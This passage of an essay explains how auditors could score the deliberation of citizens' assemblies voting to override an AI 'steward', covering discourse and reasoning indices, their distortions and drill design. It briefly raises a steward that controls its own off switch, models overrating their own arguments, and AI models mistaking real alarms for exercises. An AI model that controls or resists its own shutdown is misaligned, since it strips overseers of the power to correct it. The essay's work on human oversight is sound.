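Sturgis (2003) compared this method with deliberative polling on the same people and got broadly similar estimates. Knowledge usually had a modest effect on overall opinion, but a substantial one on a significant minority of issues.

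The method can go wrong if well-informed people differ from others in ways the survey didn't record. For example, the steward's engineers would do very well on any test about it, and many would lose their jobs if it were removed. The test also needs an answer key, and if the answers come from the steward's own briefings, the model will estimate what people would think if they believed those briefings.

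### Scoring the discussion

An auditor with transcripts can score the debate itself. The standard tool is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's rules for fair argument. Coders pick out the parts of each speech that propose a decision and score them in seven categories:

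- whether the speaker could take part without interruption
- how fully the speaker justified the proposal
- whether the speaker appealed to group interests or the common good
- respect for the groups the policy would help
- respect for other people's proposals
- respect for counterarguments
- willingness to look for a compromise

A member who only says that the steward must go scores 0 for justification. One who mentions hospital deaths without connecting them to the steward scores 1. One who explains how the steward's staffing rota caused the deaths scores 2, even if the explanation is false, and one who makes two such complete arguments scores 3.

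Two of the researchers who developed the index tested it on a 1998 House of Commons debate. They agreed on 91.5 per cent of their judgments overall, but on only 73 per cent of those about the level of justification. The index leaves out sincerity because nobody can observe a speaker's real preferences, so a group of polite lobbyists with rehearsed arguments could score very well.

Language models can now do this coding, which would let an auditor score a long assembly overnight. In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) had six models score 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models reached 0.79 on respect and civility, using categories that a model had drawn from the academic literature. An auditor of an override would care mostly about the quality of the arguments, and there the models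 agreed little more than chance, reaching only 0.08 on the original index's level of justification.

Models may also overrate their own arguments. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6-sol gave the justifications in its own debates 2.75 out of 3, while two models from other developers gave them 1.95. Neither a steward that took part in an assembly nor a model from the same developer should score it.

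### Whether reasons match conclusions

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) ignores how people talk. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, describe how it works. Before and after a forum, each member privately rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a short list of options. The analyst takes every pair of members and calculates two correlations, one for how similarly they rated the statements and one for how similarly they ranked the options. If members share an understanding of the issue, the two correlations should be close. In the version of the formula given by Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*,

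DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

Two members whose ratings correlate at 0.6 and whose rankings correlate at 0.5 have a gap of 0.1, and so do two members who disagree about nearly everything, with correlations of −0.6 and −0.5. The index therefore scores a group highly when its members' level of agreement about what to do matches their level of agreement about the reasons, even if they reach no consensus.

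One of the forums was a citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, on what to do about a road through the Daintree rainforest. At first its 12 members agreed on many of the considerations but not on what to do, which Niemeyer and colleagues blame on misleading claims by both environmental and development campaigners. The jury's DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49.

Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums, by an average of 0.113. In a Swedish study, a control group that only answered the surveys did not improve. Spending time at the start on building the group helped most, for example by having members agree on their own rules for discussion. Longer forums did no better. Combining a complex issue with direct influence on the decision seemed to hurt scores, though the evidence for this is weaker. An override assembly would face both conditions.

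There are several ways to get a misleading score:

- **Dissenters leave.** In one forum, strong climate sceptics walked out when they realised they would not prevail, and the DRI improved.
- **The statements leave something out.** If none of them mentions that the steward controls its own off switch, members can look coherent without having considered it. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) concerns having software write the statements, which would be quicker in an emergency but would move the problem to whoever chose the software.
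- **Members answer at random.** Francesco Veri, who helped to create the index, found that the standard formula can mistake two correlations near zero for agreement. In simulations for Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, purely random answers scored about 0.39 in groups of 30 and 0.68 in groups of 100.

Veri proposes a correction that gives less weight to cases where both correlations are below 0.2 in size. Random groups then score close to zero, while results from real forums barely change. An auditor should use the corrected version, particularly for a large assembly.

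A discussion can score well on quality and still raise the DRI very little. Flechtner reports on groups of five AI agents that debated topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure related to the DQI, almost the same as the 2.98 scored by people at a European deliberative poll. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the agents' DRI rose by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 for people. The agents were polite and gave reasons, but rarely disagreed about anything important.

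### Two assemblies that vote 70 to 30

Suppose two assemblies of 100 members, one in the north of a country and one in the south, each vote 70 to 30 to replace the steward. An auditor then collects these results, which are invented for this example.

| Measure | Northern assembly | Southern assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Support two weeks later | 70% | 70% |
| Members who gave the same answer both times | 94% | 60% |
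| Members with firm opinions on the mushiness index | 80% | 75% |
| Modelled informed support | 68% | 50% |
| Level of justification, from 0 to 3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Average gap between reasons and conclusions | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| DRI | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The assemblies hardly differ on three of these measures: total support is the same, both groups feel informed, and both argue politely and at length. But in the south, 20 members stopped supporting the override and 20 others started, so the share of members who gave the same answer twice is barely above the 58 per cent expected by chance. The southern members' reasons are also only weakly related to their votes. The auditor could sensibly conclude that the northern vote was considered and that the southern assembly needed another hearing.

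The auditor could not tell from any of this whether the steward was failing. If both assemblies relied on a forged document, the northern assembly's decision was considered but mistaken. If the steward really was failing, the southern assembly was right by luck, and cancelling its vote would leave the steward in place. The figures also don't show whether the 30 northerners who voted against had noticed something the others missed.

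### Coherent and wrong

A group can be stable and coherent and still be wrong. The scientists who advised Cumbria's sheep farmers might have scored very well on these measures, because their advice followed logically from a false assumption about the soil.

This objection is correct, and a better formula won't answer it. Niemeyer and colleagues designed the DRI to involve no judgment about the substance of a decision. An audit confirming that an assembly had followed its evidence would not make that evidence more accurate.

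An auditor can partly address the problem by checking the evidence separately. Before the final vote, each member could name the finding that would change their mind if it proved false. If 50 of the 70 supporters name the same hospital report, the override depends on that report, and investigators should trace it to its source and test it without the steward's help. This check would have exposed the assumption about soil only if somebody had thought to name it.

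### What a pass mark would do

Some drafters will want to make an override valid only if it reaches a minimum score. The usual objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) contains a small example of how this could happen. Its index included how much people engaged in the conversation, but the study paid a bonus to the quarter of participants who wrote the most messages, so they may have written partly to earn it. Organisers who needed a high DRI could coach members to give matching answers, or make dissenters uncomfortable enough to leave.

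A pass mark would also give opponents an easy way to block an override. Suppose the rule requires a DRI of 0.40, and the northern assembly is on course for 0.50. If ten of its 100 members fill in the survey so that their reasons don't fit their conclusions, they affect 19 per cent of all pairs. If the gap in those pairs rises from 0.25 to 0.6, the score falls to 0.37 and the override fails. Ten members would have blocked a decision that 70 supported, whereas it takes 34 to block one even under a two-thirds threshold.

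It is also unclear where to set the threshold. Bächtiger and Lindell observe that research has not produced threshold values for high and low deliberative quality. DRI scores are strictly comparable only when they come from the same survey, so a threshold taken from a forum about a road would mean little for a steward.

Auditors would do better to give their results to the deciding body as advice. During a one-week delay, they could compare members' first and second votes, check the most important findings and report any problem before the override takes effect. The losing side would quote an unfavorable report for years, but the majority could still answer it and go ahead. Auditors should report in the same way on votes to keep the steward, since renewing its mandate out of habit can be just as thoughtless.

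The remaining option is to collect the scores and publish them only after the decision is final. People then have much less reason to manipulate them, but they come too late to improve that decision. This option suits the DQI and the DRI, which need careful preparation and whose meaning in an emergency is still unclear. An override's validity should depend only on facts that officials can check quickly, such as whether both votes took place.

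### Trying the rule out first

A country may have only a few real overrides in a century, far too few to learn from. Drills could supply more cases. The test assemblies suggested earlier would judge the records of real automated systems during a simulated scare, and researchers could also use them to test the measures themselves. Because the organisers would know which systems had failed, they could check whether assemblies with a high DRI were right more often than those with a low one. If they weren't, auditors could stop using the DRI.

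The organisers could also assign different rules at random, so that some assemblies voted at once, some waited a week and some needed a two-thirds majority. Comparing the rules would take many assemblies. If 16 of 20 assemblies examining failed systems voted for an override, and 4 of 20 examining sound systems did, the estimated separating power would be 4, but the true figure could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10. With 100 assemblies of each kind and the same proportions, the range would narrow to 2.7 to 6.

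Researchers have so far tested only parts of this. The cooling-off experiments tested delays on decisions about small sums of money. The forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied involved real people and real issues, but mostly had no correct answer to compare with the result. AI agents would be cheaper than people and might help to find loopholes in a rule. But the AI groups that Flechtner studied started with about a third of the diversity of opinion found in human assemblies. In a small pilot, giving the agents different personas made them more diverse than people, but their DRI did not improve. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but simulated citizens alone are not a sound basis for setting a country's delay or threshold.

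People who take part in a drill should agree beforehand to hear false alarms, and the organisers should tell them afterwards what was invented. Organisers should not spread a fake scare among the general public, because it could start a real override and would make people doubt the next genuine warning. Even participants who had agreed might learn to assume that any alarm was an exercise. Anthropic's models made a similar mistake in the 2026 break-ins. Officials who take part in drills should therefore have a way to confirm within minutes, without relying on the steward, whether an alarm is real.
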